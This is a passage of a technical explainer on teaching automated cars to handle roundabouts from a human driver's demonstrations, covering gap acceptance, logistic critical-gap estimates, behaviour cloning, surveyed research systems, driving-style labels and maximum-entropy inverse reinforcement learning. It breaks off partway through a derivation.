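# Learning a driver's strategy for roundabouts from repeated demonstrations, and the risks of a human teacher

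## What a driver decides at a roundabout, and what a car could learn from it

A roundabout is a junction where traffic moves one way around a central island and entering vehicles give way to those already circulating. Engineers in the United Kingdom developed the modern form in the 1960s, according to Hu's *Roundabouts*, an overview for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Many roundabouts have no traffic lights. Within a few seconds, each driver judges when to join, which lane to use and when to leave, while the other drivers are doing the same.

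An automated car has to make those judgements too. Engineers can record a person driving through roundabouts many times and train the car's software on the recordings, which is called learning from demonstration or imitation learning. A competent driver already handles situations that are hard to write rules for. But the driver may also cut across cyclists or enter too fast, and the recordings will include that behaviour.

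For people in cars, roundabouts are much safer than the junctions they replace. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) factsheet *Roundabouts Save Lives* (2025) reports an average reduction of 82% in fatal and injury crashes. MnDOT's *Roundabouts* reports smaller reductions in Minnesota, where the injury crash rate fell by 61% at intersections with single-lane roundabouts and by 42% across all types. A second lane seems to reduce the benefit. Hu cites US studies in which two-lane roundabouts brought smaller reductions, or even increases, although crashes at those in Washington state then fell by about 9% a year as drivers got used to them. Hu also cites a review of 39 US roundabouts, in which most crashes at single-lane sites involved an entering and a circulating vehicle, while most at multi-lane sites involved an exiting and a circulating vehicle.

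Cyclists are the exception. *The effects of roundabouts on traffic safety for bicyclists* (Daniels, Nuyts and Wets, 2008) compared accidents before and after 91 junctions in Flanders were converted to roundabouts. Injury accidents involving cyclists rose by 27%, and those with fatal or serious injuries by 41–46%. In built-up areas the rise in injury accidents was 48%, while outside them there was no significant effect. The study could not correct for changes in traffic volume, so some of the rise may reflect busier junctions. Streetsblog USA's *Not all roundabouts are created equal when it comes to bicycle safety* (2022) describes a review of 49 studies that found the same overall pattern, with large differences between designs. *Modeling Driving Behavior at Roundabouts* (Zhao, Käthner and colleagues) cites earlier research in which the two most dangerous situations were a car entering while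 a cyclist circulates, and a car leaving across the path of a cyclist riding alongside it.

### One passage through a two-lane roundabout

In Britain, traffic circulates clockwise at roundabouts. A driver who wants to go straight on at a four-arm roundabout with two lanes can find the relevant advice in rules 184 to 190 of the Highway Code.

The driver first picks a lane. The Code assigns the left-hand lane for the first exit and the right-hand lane for a right turn. For an exit in between, it specifies only "the appropriate lane", so the driver chooses unless signs or markings indicate which lane to use. *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (Tian, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between the outer and inner lanes. Staying in the outer lane is generally safer. The inner lane is a shorter path, but it exposes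 the car to vehicles coming up behind in that lane.

Drivers should also fit their approach speed to traffic conditions, but no rule sets a specific speed. One driver brakes early and arrives almost stopped, ready to wait, while another approaches at 15 mph, timing the arrival to a gap in traffic. Official guidance for Northern Ireland, in nidirect's *Appendix*, favours keeping moving if the way is clear.

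At the line, the driver decides whether to enter or wait. The driver should give priority to traffic from the right, which settles who goes first when two vehicles would meet. But each driver has to judge how far away a circulating car must be before it no longer matters, and this is probably where people differ most.

Signalling leaves less to the driver's judgement. For this exit, the driver normally gives no signal on the approach, then signals left after passing the exit before it. But according to the Code, other people may signal wrongly or not at all, so the driver has to decide how far to trust another car's signal. On the roundabout, the driver should stay in lane until it is time to move towards the exit, and again has to judge when to move and in front of whom. Finally, the driver decides whether to leave or continue. Under Rule H3, in the Highway Code's *Introduction*, drivers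 should not cut across a cyclist who is going ahead around the roundabout, and should wait for a safe gap if necessary. A driver who cannot leave safely can go round again.

Nearly all of this is advice. In the Code, "MUST" marks a legal requirement, and in rules 184 to 190 it appears only in the rule about passing round the central markings of a mini-roundabout. Breaking a "should" rule is not in itself an offence, but a court may use the breach as evidence of liability.

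A driver who has priority at a roundabout still has to decide how to respond when another car merges in front. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulated copy of a University of Michigan test track. In 222 runs, another car merged in front of Autoware as it circulated, and the two collided in 102 of them. In most of those collisions, Autoware reacted within 1.5 seconds but barely braked. The testers had picked cases that demanded a response, so the results don't estimate a crash rate on the road, but they do show that a car can respond badly to a merge even when it has the right of way.

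### The vocabulary

A *run* is one recorded drive through a junction, from approach to exit. Zhao and colleagues asked thirteen people to drive simulated tracks containing fourteen roundabouts, three times each, so every participant produced 42 runs. A run becomes a *demonstration* when a car learns from it. *Manoeuvre choices* are the discrete decisions within a run (enter or wait, inner or outer lane, leave or continue).

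A driver's *strategy* is the pattern behind those choices across situations. For example, someone might always go straight on from the outer lane, and accept a shorter gap in traffic when already rolling than from a standstill. *Driving style* is how the person carries out the strategy: how hard they accelerate into the circle and how close they sit behind the car in front. Definitions vary. *STAGE* (2026), which proposes a method for personalised driving, defines style as variation in driving that comes from individual habits "while adhering to safety standards". Recordings of a real person's driving may not meet that last condition.

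The *gap* is the time before the next circulating vehicle reaches the point where the entering car would join. If that vehicle is 32 metres from the point and travelling at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), the gap is 4 seconds. When the entering car is still approaching, its own arrival time also matters, so *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) subtracts it from the circulating vehicle's. If the entering car is 2 seconds from the point, the 4-second gap leaves a margin of 2 seconds.

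*Time to collision* is the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. It gives the time until they touch if neither changes speed. Some authors use the name for the gap, which is a different quantity. Suppose the driver takes the 4-second gap and accelerates from rest at 2 metres per second squared. Two seconds later the entering car is doing 4 metres per second, and the other car is 15 metres behind, still doing 8. They are closing at 4 metres per second, so the time to collision is 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 seconds. After one more second the distance has shrunk to 12 metres, but the closing speed has dropped to 2 metres per second, so the time to collision has risen to 6 seconds. If the driver had stayed at 4 metres per second, it would have fallen instead.

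A *policy* is a rule or trained model that maps a situation to an action. "Circulating car 3 seconds away, own car stationary: wait" is one line of a very simple policy. A *reward function* is a score that the driver is assumed to be trying to raise, usually a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured properties of a situation or trajectory. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network*, write it as

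$$R = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{\Phi}$$

where $\mathbf{\Phi}$ lists six features and $\mathbf{w}$ holds their weights. Four of the features are penalties, for overlapping another vehicle's zone, leaving the road, leaving the proper lane and coming uncomfortably close to another vehicle. The other two reward progress towards the target lane and speed.

A simplified example with two features shows how the weights determine the choice. Suppose a driver loses 1 point for each second of delay and 4 points for squeezing in close ahead of another car. If the driver can either squeeze in now or wait 6 seconds for a clear road, entering scores −4 and waiting scores −6, so the driver enters. If the penalty for squeezing in were 10 points, the same driver would wait.

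### Why a fixed rule does badly

The simplest program for deciding whether to enter or wait compares the gap with a fixed number. *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (2017) uses such a rule as a baseline. The car divides each approaching vehicle's distance by its speed, and starts to cross once the resulting time has stayed above a threshold for two consecutive 0.1-second steps.

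Set the threshold at five seconds and the trouble depends on the traffic. If circulating vehicles pass at random, at an average rate of $q$ per second, a driver who insists on a gap of $T$ seconds waits on average

$$\frac{e^{qT}-1}{q}-T$$

seconds. With 600 vehicles an hour, that is about 3 seconds for a five-second rule and 2 for a four-second rule, and nobody would notice the difference. With 1,800 an hour the figures are 17 and 9. One second of extra caution nearly doubles the wait, and a queue builds behind. (Real traffic arrives in bunches, so the numbers are only a guide.)

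Lowering the threshold everywhere would not work, because a gap that is comfortable for a quick car on a small, dry roundabout may be too short for a loaded van on a wet uphill entry. In their 2019 simulations, which included roundabouts, Tian and colleagues found that a car driving by a fixed threshold crashed when the threshold was small and ended in deadlock when it was large. Drivers also differ in the gaps they accept. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites 1,573 observations of Californian drivers turning left across oncoming traffic. The median accepted gap was 6 seconds, but 15% of accepted gaps were 4.1 seconds or shorter, and the upper part of the range reached 8.6 seconds. The automated car in that paper's simulation used 5 seconds. Accepted gaps alone overstate the gap drivers need, since someone who took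 8.6 seconds might have accepted 5. Estimating a person's critical gap (the one they are as likely to take as to refuse) also requires data on the gaps they refused.

Experienced drivers also use information from the scene that a gap in seconds leaves out. *Adaptive Tactical Behaviour Planner for Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Rodrigues, McGordon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a driver waiting to enter while another car approaches from the arm on the right. Normally the waiting driver would let it go first. But if a third vehicle, already on the circle, is about to pass in front of that arm, the car on the right will have to stop for it, and the waiting driver can go. The planners of the time stopped whenever any such vehicle was near, so they missed openings and held up traffic. Rodrigues and colleagues proposed a planner that is modelled on how experienced drivers perceive, predict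 and act, and that splits the roundabout into entry, intermediate and exit phases.

Ten years later, excess caution persists, at least in open-source software. When Liu and colleagues had Autoware merge into a roundabout with one car circulating, it collided in 8 of 120 runs. Of the other 112 runs, 99 fell into the most cautious category for post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it. That category starts at five seconds, while researchers who study human traffic treat anything above two seconds as normal interaction. The collisions happened in the runs that began with the least time to spare, where Autoware didn't brake hard enough. Because the testers treated the system as a black box, the results can't be attributed to a gap threshold. But a threshold that accepted smaller gaps would presumably have shortened the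 waits without preventing the collisions.

### Why the car's own driver

None of this explains why a car should learn from one particular person, since a manufacturer could pool data from thousands of drivers. Most manufacturers do something similar. Dong, Li and colleagues (*Driving Like Yourself*, 2026) note that most end-to-end systems, which use one neural network to turn sensor data into driving commands, learn a single average style. To study individual styles, they had 50 people repeatedly drive the same four simulated routes, which included roundabouts.

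The usual arguments for personalising a car's driving concern its user. Dong and colleagues expect it to improve comfort, trust and acceptance, and *StyleDrive* (2025), which introduces a dataset labelled by driving style, adds perceived safety. *STAGE* gives a more concrete reason, which is that users lose trust in a car that behaves very differently from a human driver and become more likely to take over. At a roundabout, a user could grab the wheel halfway through an entry. The papers mostly take these claims as premises, and *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites research on both sides of whether people want a car that drives as they do.

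Another argument for imitating human drivers is that other road users have long practice at reading them, so a car that enters and leaves a roundabout as a human driver would should be easier to anticipate. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found that drivers cutting in left a smaller gap in front of a Waymo robotaxi than in front of human-driven cars (a median of 7.58 metres against 9.57), and the difference persisted after matching for speed. They suggest that people have learned to expect conservative driving. If so, the Waymo car is already predictable, and other drivers take advantage of it. That weakens the usual argument from predictability, but leaves a case for driving in a way that others are less inclined to exploit. The data concern lane changes, and drivers at roundabouts may behave differently. Any ordinary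 human style would also do, so the car need not imitate its owner in particular.

### Copying the choices, or inferring their aim

A car can learn a strategy from demonstrations in two ways. In *behaviour cloning*, it trains a policy to predict what the driver did in each recorded situation, such as whether the driver entered given the gap, speed and lane. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, it looks for a reward function that would make sense of the driver's choices, including, for instance, how many seconds of delay the driver will accept to avoid squeezing in ahead of another car. It then plans its own choices to score well on that function. Cloning needs no theory of what the driver wants, but it has little data to guide it when a situation looks unlike the recordings. With an inferred reward function, the car can apply the driver's trade-offs to a roundabout the driver has never seen,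 provided the inference was right. If the driver habitually enters too close to cyclists, a cloned policy will tend to do the same, while an inferred reward function may represent the habit as a low weight on cyclists' safety, which the car would then apply in places where the driver never took that risk.

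## Recording the runs and copying the driver's choices

### What to record

A useful recording captures the situation the driver faced and what the driver did. It consists mainly of a log, updated several times a second, of the position and speed of the car and every nearby vehicle. Engineers also need a map of the roundabout, because a gap depends on where the entering car would join the traffic. At a two-lane roundabout, each circulating lane has its own gap, and a driver crossing to the inner lane needs a long enough gap in both.

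*Machine learning-based decision-making for autonomous vehicles at roundabouts* (Wang, 2022) lists other vehicles' intentions, along with their positions and speeds, among the influences on a decision to join. Intentions are hard to log. Suppose a circulating car is 3 seconds away, the driver waits for it, and it then leaves by the exit just before the driver's entry. Software that later calculates gaps from the times at which cars passed the entry would miss this car, and so would miss that the driver refused a gap on the evidence available at the time. The log should therefore record the gap as it looked when the driver made the choice and, separately, what the other car did next.

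*Adaptive behaviour selection for autonomous vehicle through naturalistic speed planning* (Rodrigues, McGordon and Marco, 2017) describes a simulator experiment in which ten people drove up to a single-lane roundabout while another car approached from the entry with priority. In seven scenarios that car continued round into the driver's path, and in another seven it took the first exit and stayed out of the way. The drivers didn't know which to expect, and some stopped for a car that then took the first exit.

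A camera pointed at the driver records glances, which can show whether the driver looked towards a cyclist before pulling out. Drivers can also say what they are thinking as they drive, a method called the think-aloud protocol, or comment afterwards on a video of the run. A remark like "she's slowing down, I can go" gives a reason that would otherwise have to be inferred from a log of positions. But talking while driving takes some attention away from the road, and drivers may give a plausible reason for something they did out of habit.

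### Cutting a run into decisions

A run is continuous and manoeuvre choices are discrete, so someone has to decide where in the run each choice falls. For entering the roundabout, the obvious place is the yield line. *Autonomous Vehicle Action Planning Using Behavior Prediction*, a Toyota patent (Okumura, James and colleagues, 2016), uses the line as the decision point and divides an entry into four states. The car begins in "approach", goes to either "wait" or "enter", and finishes in "merge".

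Human drivers seem to decide whether to stop or continue well before they reach the line, as Rodrigues and colleagues found in the 2017 experiment. The drivers' speed started to change at roughly the distance they would need to stop safely. For a car doing 40 km/h and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, that is about 25 metres, or two to three seconds before the line. A circulating car that was 6 seconds away when the driver decided will be 3 or 4 seconds away when the driver gets there. An engineer who logs the gap at the line will conclude that drivers accept much shorter gaps than they really do. Logging the margin instead (the gap minus the entering car's own arrival time) removes most of the error, because both times shrink together.

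A driver who stops at the line must decide whether to take each gap in the traffic. If the gaps are 2.1, 2.8 and 4.3 seconds and the driver takes the last, the run contains two refusals and one acceptance. Some systems instead treat every video frame as a decision. At 30 frames per second, a ten-second wait then produces 300 nearly identical examples of waiting. A model fitted to frames estimates the chance that the driver moves off in the next thirtieth of a second, rather than the chance that the driver takes the gap.

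Later in the run, the driver chooses at each exit whether to leave or continue. *Driving Behavior Prediction at Roundabouts Based on Integrated Simulation Platform* (2018) describes a study of that choice, in which ten people drove four roundabout layouts in a simulator among other vehicles with varied styles of movement. The researchers trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to predict what a driver would do at the next exit. It predicted well on examples held back from individual trees, but those examples came from the same ten drivers, so the result is only weak evidence of how well it would predict a new driver's choices.

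### Why refused gaps matter

If a spreadsheet lists 200 gaps that the driver entered and none that the driver refused, the best-fitting model will put the chance of entering at 100% for any gap, even one of half a second. A car trained on that spreadsheet would always go, because the data contains no example of the driver waiting.

The average accepted gap can't replace the missing rows, because it depends heavily on the traffic. For example, a driver might accept every gap above 3.5 seconds and refuse the rest. If vehicles pass at random at an average rate of $q$ per second, the gaps this driver accepts average $3.5 + 1/q$ seconds, which is 9.5 seconds with 600 vehicles an hour and 5.5 seconds with 1,800. An engineer comparing the two averages might think the driver had become bolder, even though only the traffic had changed.

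Each run also provides more information when the road is busy. Under the same assumptions, the driver refuses fewer than one gap per entry in the lighter traffic and nearly five in the heavier traffic.

When several people's recordings go into one dataset, refused gaps skew the model towards cautious drivers, though nobody chose this. A cautious driver who turns down five gaps before taking one supplies six rows, while a bold driver who takes the first supplies only one. If the aim is to learn from one person, fitting a model to that person's recordings alone avoids the problem.

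### Fitting one driver's critical gap

With both kinds of row in hand, a standard way to summarise the driver is a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{enter}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+b\cdot\text{gap})}}$$

Fitting the curve means finding the values of $a$ and $b$ that make the driver's recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the fit gives $a=-7$ and $b=2$ per second. The critical gap is the gap at which the chance of entering is 50%. This happens when $a+b\cdot\text{gap}=0$, so the critical gap is 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 seconds. At a gap of 2.5 seconds, the chance of entering is $1/(1+e^{2})$, or about 12%, and at 4.5 seconds it is about 88%.

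The value of $b$ describes how consistent the driver is. A second driver with $a=-35$ and $b=10$ has the same critical gap, but the chance of entering rises from 12% at 3.3 seconds to 88% at 3.7. One run each would probably not distinguish the two drivers, since both are likely to refuse a 2.5-second gap and accept a 4.5-second one. Repeated runs do, because the first driver will sometimes take a 3-second gap and sometimes refuse a 4-second one, while the second will almost never do either.

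The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes four times as many. For the first driver, with gaps spread evenly between 2 and 5 seconds, the standard error of the critical gap after $n$ decisions is about $1.3/\sqrt{n}$ seconds. That gives these approximate 95% ranges:

| Decisions recorded | Critical gap (seconds) | Steepness $b$ (per second) |
|---|---|---|
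| 20 | 3.5 ± 0.6 | 2 ± 1.7 |
| 80 | 3.5 ± 0.3 | 2 ± 0.8 |
| 320 | 3.5 ± 0.14 | 2 ± 0.4 |

Twenty decisions are enough to show that the driver isn't a five-second driver, but they tell us almost nothing about the driver's consistency. Each participant in Zhao and colleagues' study drove 42 runs, which would yield about 80 decisions if there were one refusal per run. These figures treat decisions as independent, but successive choices in one run are not quite independent, since people may lose patience as they wait. Decisions about gaps close to the critical gap tell us the most about where it lies. A choice about a 3.5-second gap gives nearly 40 times as much of this information as a choice about a 6-second gap, which this driver would almost always accept.

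All of this assumes that only the gap matters to the driver. Suppose the driver follows two strict rules, entering at any gap over 3 seconds when already rolling and over 4 seconds from a standstill. To someone who fits the gap alone, the driver will seem inconsistent between 3 and 4 seconds, despite following the rules every time. Adding a term for whether the car is rolling fixes this. With $a=-8$, $b=2$ and an extra 2 when rolling, the critical gap is 4 seconds from a standstill and 3 when rolling. Anything else that affects the driver but is missing from the log, such as a glance at an impatient car in the mirror, will also look like randomness. Repetition can separate a steady rule from run-to-run variation only to the extent that the log shows that two situations were the same.

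### From the curve to a policy

Fitting that curve is behaviour cloning on a very small scale. Larger versions replace the single gap with dozens of measurements or a camera image, and the curve with a neural network, but are trained in much the same way. For each recorded situation, the model assigns a probability to each action. The penalty is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the action the driver took. If the model gives entering a probability of 88% and the driver enters, the penalty is about 0.13. If the driver waits, it is about 2.1. Training adjusts the model over many passes through the data to reduce the total penalty.

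That penalty is the same whether the model predicts "enter" when the driver waited or "wait" when the driver entered, although on the road the first mistake can cause a crash and the second usually causes a delay of a few seconds. Engineers can weight the two mistakes differently, but the weighting then reflects their judgment instead of the driver's.

They also have to decide how the car turns a probability into an action. If it always takes the likelier option, it follows a strict 3.5-second rule and is more consistent than the driver in the example. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it also copies the driver's inconsistency, including entering 12% of 2.5-second gaps. A car that picks at random should do so only once per gap, because redrawing a 12% chance ten times a second gives a 72% chance of entering within one second.

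### What four roundabout systems took from their drivers

Researchers have been building roundabout systems from human driving for about a decade. Four of these systems, all from before 2025, differ mainly in how much of the decision comes from the driver rather than the engineers.

In 2016, Rodrigues and colleagues proposed an adaptive tactical behaviour planner for the Warwick system, designed without driver data. At each decision point, it would estimate the payoff of every available behaviour, such as stopping, creeping or cruising, and pick the best. A simulator experiment in 2017 supplied the driver data. The simulator steered, so participants controlled only their speed. Ten people each drove the 14 scenarios once, producing 140 recordings, which the researchers sorted by whether the driver stopped and whether the two cars' paths overlapped. In all four groups, the median driver slowed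 to 18–20 km/h for the curve. Drivers who stopped for a conflicting car often crept forward before setting off.

The researchers turned these patterns into a family of smooth speed profiles for the car to choose from. The choice itself used a minimum time gap and a penalty,

$$Q = a\cdot\text{discomfort} + b\cdot\text{waiting},$$

with the weights (unrelated to the $a$ and $b$ of the logistic curve) and the time gap set by hand. The gap was 0.7 seconds for an assertive car and 1.5 for a defensive one. So the car slowed down and sped up like a person, but its willingness to enter was an engineering decision.

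On the same 14 scenarios, the assertive car got through ahead of the priority vehicle more often than the human drivers did. Rodrigues and colleagues attribute this to the car's consistency, since people sometimes drive the same scenario differently. They may well be right, but each person drove each scenario only once, so the experiment can't measure how much one person's driving varies. Two of the ten people, both of whom the researchers classed as assertive, collided with the other car. Engineers could leave such drivers out of the examples the car learns from, at least where the danger is this obvious.

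James, Okumura and colleagues (2016), in *Challenges in Perception and Decision Making for Intelligent Automotive Vehicles*, trained a classifier on labelled demonstrations to make the high-level decision about merging. Their main difficulty was that they had few demonstrations. Several cars at once make this shortage much worse. If one other car can be in any of 20 kinds of situation, three cars can be in 8,000 combinations, and no driver will demonstrate them all. The patent by several of the same researchers describes a system that judges each car separately, using a function learned from the demonstrations, and enters only if every judgement allows it. A further function handles cars that affect one another, for example when one will have to stop for another. With this system, the demonstrations need to cover something closer to 20 situations than 8,000.

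The classifier used four measurements of an approaching car: its speed, its heading relative to the road, its distance from the merge point, and its distance from the nearest place where it could turn off. The last measurement presumably helps predict whether the car will turn off before it reaches the merge point.

Requiring every judgement to agree makes the car cautious in traffic. If the function wrongly outputs "wait" for 5% of harmless cars, independently of each other, the car will wait unnecessarily 14% of the time when three harmless cars are present. The system in the patent can also predict what another car will do by applying the same learned function from that car's point of view, as though its driver would choose as the demonstrator would. A car that learned from a bold owner would therefore predict that other drivers will be bold too.

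James and colleagues had to label driving that they could only watch. In *Think Aloud Protocol and Decision Tree for Driver Behavior Modeling at Roundabouts* (Monsalve Piqueras, Aliane and colleagues, 2023), the drivers helped to supply the labels by speaking their intentions aloud as they drove through simple roundabouts on real roads, with other vehicles present. The researchers used the speech to build a dataset of intentions and driving conditions, and fitted a decision tree to it. The fitting algorithm looks for the measurement and cut-off that best separate one choice from another, splits the data there, and repeats the process on each part. Each path through the finished tree is an if–then rule. An invented example is "if the nearest car is more than 25 metres away and my speed is above 10 km/h, enter". The team describe the accuracy as promising. The driver's words can also reveal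 a decision before the car's movement does, which helps when drivers decide well before the line.

The camera-based system from Wang's line of research relied least on engineers to choose the measurements. From October 2016 to April 2018, the researchers filmed nearly 50 roundabouts in Leicestershire through a car's right-hand window, which faces the priority traffic in Britain. One network found the vehicles in each frame, and another program estimated how every part of the picture was moving. The system kept only the movement inside the vehicle outlines. A policy network trained on 16,380 images, each labelled with an expert driver's action, then chose "wait" or "go".

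On 1,800 test images, the best version agreed with the driver 96.2% of the time. Always waiting would have scored 56%. But all the images came from 130 videos, and frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so the score reflects far fewer than 1,800 separate decisions. The accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the errors were decisions to enter when the driver had waited. Processing a frame took 0.43 seconds, during which a car at 8 metres per second covers more than 3 metres. The team considered this delay acceptable for their aim of advising a human driver.

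The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, giving it 1 point whenever it matched the driver and 0 otherwise. This is still copying, because the reward measures agreement with the driver, not progress towards what the driver was trying to achieve. The same small network reached 87.4% when trained as an ordinary classifier, and the researchers attributed the difference to treating the approach as a sequence of decisions. That explanation is doubtful, because the next frame in a recorded video is the same whatever the network chooses, so looking ahead shouldn't change which action scores best. With a different network, VGG-16, the advantage was under one percentage point (93.3% against 92.6%), so details of the training may account for much of the difference.

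Newer end-to-end systems go further and have no separate wait-or-go decision for anyone to inspect.

### Readable rules or a neural network

If a driver habitually cuts in front of cyclists, an engineer might find the habit in a decision tree learned from the driver's runs by reading the branches. In a neural network, the habit is spread over thousands or millions of numbers, so the engineer has to find it by testing. That is the main argument for readable rules, and the usual reply is that rules can't match a network's performance.

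*Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) tries to answer that reply. The method uses inductive logic programming, a search for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A person labelled artificial motorway scenes according to whether an action, such as moving into the right-hand lane, would be fatal, risky or efficient. The software described each scene by which of eight zones around the car held another vehicle, and whether that vehicle was faster or slower. The method produced rules such as that changing lane to the right is fatal if a vehicle occupies the zone on the right or there is no lane there. Ten such rules, applied in order of importance, determine the lane and how the speed is controlled.

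The researchers compared the learned rules with three neural imitation methods in simulated driving based on HighD and NGSim, two sets of recorded motorway traffic. They report that the rules can outperform the networks. Learning each rule took a fraction of a second, while training the networks took 13 to 20 hours. The basic network was trained on over 160,000 recorded examples.

These results don't settle the matter for roundabouts, because motorway traffic all moves the same way and nobody has to give way at a line. The comparison was also uneven, since the networks had to extract a policy from what drivers did, including their mistakes, while the rules came from clean judgements by someone who already knew which actions were dangerous. Much of the knowledge was already in the labels and the choice of zones.

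The software also handles continuous numbers poorly. The researchers had to define a significant speed difference themselves (5 km/h), and the rules refer only to whether a following distance is "safe". At a roundabout, the car needs to learn the actual number. The rule "enter if the gap is safe" is readable, but it leaves out the 3.5 seconds that distinguishes this driver from others. A decision tree does better because it finds its own cut-offs.

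Inconsistent drivers would also be a difficulty. When the researchers deliberately flipped between 2% and 20% of the labels, the quality of the learned rules fell significantly. Real choices near the critical gap resemble flipped labels. If gaps were spread evenly between 2 and 5 seconds, about 21% of the choices made by the driver with $a=-7$ and $b=2$ would break a strict 3.5-second rule. The logistic curve can handle such data because it models the probability of entering. For a single decision like entering, a sensible compromise would be to estimate the driver's critical gap statistically, separately for a few conditions such as rolling or stationary, and write the results as readable rules.

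Even when the rules are readable, an engineer can find a habit in them only if they have a term for it. In *Symbolic Imitation Learning* the zones contain vehicles, so no rule would show whether the person who labelled the scenes had been careless about cyclists.

### Labelling an entry as aggressive, normal or conservative

Another way to use recordings is to sort them by driving style and let the car's user pick a style. *StyleDrive* sorts nearly 30,000 scenes from recordings of more than 16 drivers in Singapore and the United States. At a roundabout entry, a program first checks whether other vehicles are likely to merge at the same time. If so, it labels the entry aggressive when the car accelerates assertively or changes speed in a way typical of a fast entry, and conservative when the car moves slowly and steadily or clearly brakes first. If not, it labels the entry aggressive when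 the car is fast or accelerates strongly, and conservative when the entry is slow and smooth. In both cases, it labels anything in between normal. The researchers based the thresholds on how drivers in the dataset behaved and had experts check them.

Apart from the merging check, these rules depend mainly on the car's own motion. They have no threshold for the gap in seconds, so they could classify a driver who rolls gently into a 2-second gap as conservative.

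A vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about video, then provides a second label. The scene counts as aggressive if either source labels it aggressive, conservative only if both label it conservative, and normal otherwise. People review borderline cases. The researchers chose this rule because both sources tended to pick up real signs of aggression, while the model often confused conservative driving with normal. The rule raises the share of aggressive labels relative to conservative ones. If each source labels 5% of entries aggressive and 5% conservative, and they agree on half of each, the combined labels will be 7.5% aggressive and 2.5% conservative. The published shares for roundabout entries are 8.6% aggressive and 2.3% conservative.

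Abu Hamad et al. (2024), in *Driver Behavior at Roundabouts in Mixed Traffic*, got rather different results at three German roundabouts. They used an algorithm to group drivers by how their vehicles moved, and most drivers fell into the conservative and normal groups. Both results can be right, because the roads and drivers differ. But each dataset's "aggressive" label depends on one team's procedure, so a user who selects "aggressive" would get that team's definition.

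*StyleDrive* also tested whether the labels help a car to imitate people. When DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end driving network, received the label as an extra input, its planned paths came about 14% closer to the human ones on average. Part of that improvement is probably due to the label coming from the same stretch of driving that the network has to predict, so the label "aggressive" hints at how far the car went. The network's overall score on the benchmark, which adjusts some of its standards to the labelled style, rose from 79.3 to 84.1 with the correct labels. It was still 83.5 with every scene marked "normal", so most of the gain doesn't depend on giving the network the right style for each scene.

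These labels also describe individual scenes rather than drivers. The same driver can enter one roundabout aggressively and the next conservatively, depending on the traffic or whether they are late for work. *StyleDrive* does not solve the separate problem of inferring a user's style from a long record of their driving.

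## Inferring what the driver is trading off

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a driver's recorded choices to estimate how they trade off competing goals, such as how long they would wait to avoid squeezing in ahead of somebody. A label such as "aggressive" doesn't specify this trade-off, and a critical gap approximates it only for situations like the recorded ones.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng estimated an expert driver's reward function from two minutes of simulator driving, according to *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning* (You, Lu and colleagues, 2019). Since then, driving researchers have mostly used maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model taxi drivers' routes.

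### From scores to probabilities

Engineers start by choosing the features and measuring them for each trajectory that the driver could have taken. The score is the same kind of weighted sum as before, written here as

$$R = \theta\cdot\mathbf{f}$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ lists the features and $\theta$ their weights.

For example, a driver at the yield line might have two options. The features are delay, in seconds, and closeness to another car, on a scale from 0 (nobody near) to 1 (touching). Entering now causes no delay but has a closeness of 0.3, so $\mathbf{f}=(0,\,0.3)$. Waiting for a clear road takes 6 seconds, so $\mathbf{f}=(6,\,0)$. The engineers begin with a guess, $\theta=(-0.2,\,-5)$. Under that guess, entering scores −1.5 and waiting scores −1.2, so waiting is slightly better.

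Real drivers don't always take the better option. A method that assumed they did would have to discard a correct guess after a single slip. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes only that better trajectories are more likely:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\text{trajectory})}}{\sum e^{\beta R}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the driver picks the better-scoring option. At $\beta=0$ the driver chooses at random. If one of two options is a point better, the driver takes it 73% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 99% of the time at $\beta=5$. Since $\beta$ only ever appears multiplied by the weights, the data cannot separate the two, and researchers usually fix $\beta$ at 1. The ratio between the weights then expresses the trade-off, while their overall size expresses the driver's consistency.

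With two options, the formula reduces to the logistic curve used earlier for the critical gap. In the example, the probability of entering is $1/(1+e^{0.3})$, or about 43%.

Ziebart and colleagues chose the exponential because, of the many probability models that reproduce a driver's average delay and average closeness, it has the maximum entropy, meaning the most even spread. Any other would include preferences unsupported by the data. As a result, trajectories with equal scores get equal probabilities. If waiting, entering the outer lane and entering the inner lane all score the same, maximum-entropy IRL gives each a probability of one third. A model that first splits the probability between entering and waiting, and then between lanes, gives waiting a half.

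### One update

As with the logistic curve, the aim is to make the driver's recorded choices as probable as possible. For one demonstration with features $\mathbf{f}_D$, the logarithm of its probability is

$$\log P = \beta\,\theta\cdot\mathbf{f}_D - \log\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\mathbf{f}_i}$$

To see how to change $\theta$, take the derivative. The first term gives $\beta\,\mathbf{f}_D$. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of what is inside it, divided by what is inside it, so the second term gives

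$$\frac{\sum_i \beta\,\mathbf{f}_i\,e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\mathbf{f}_i}}{\sum_i e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\mathbf{f}_i}} = \beta\sum_i P_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

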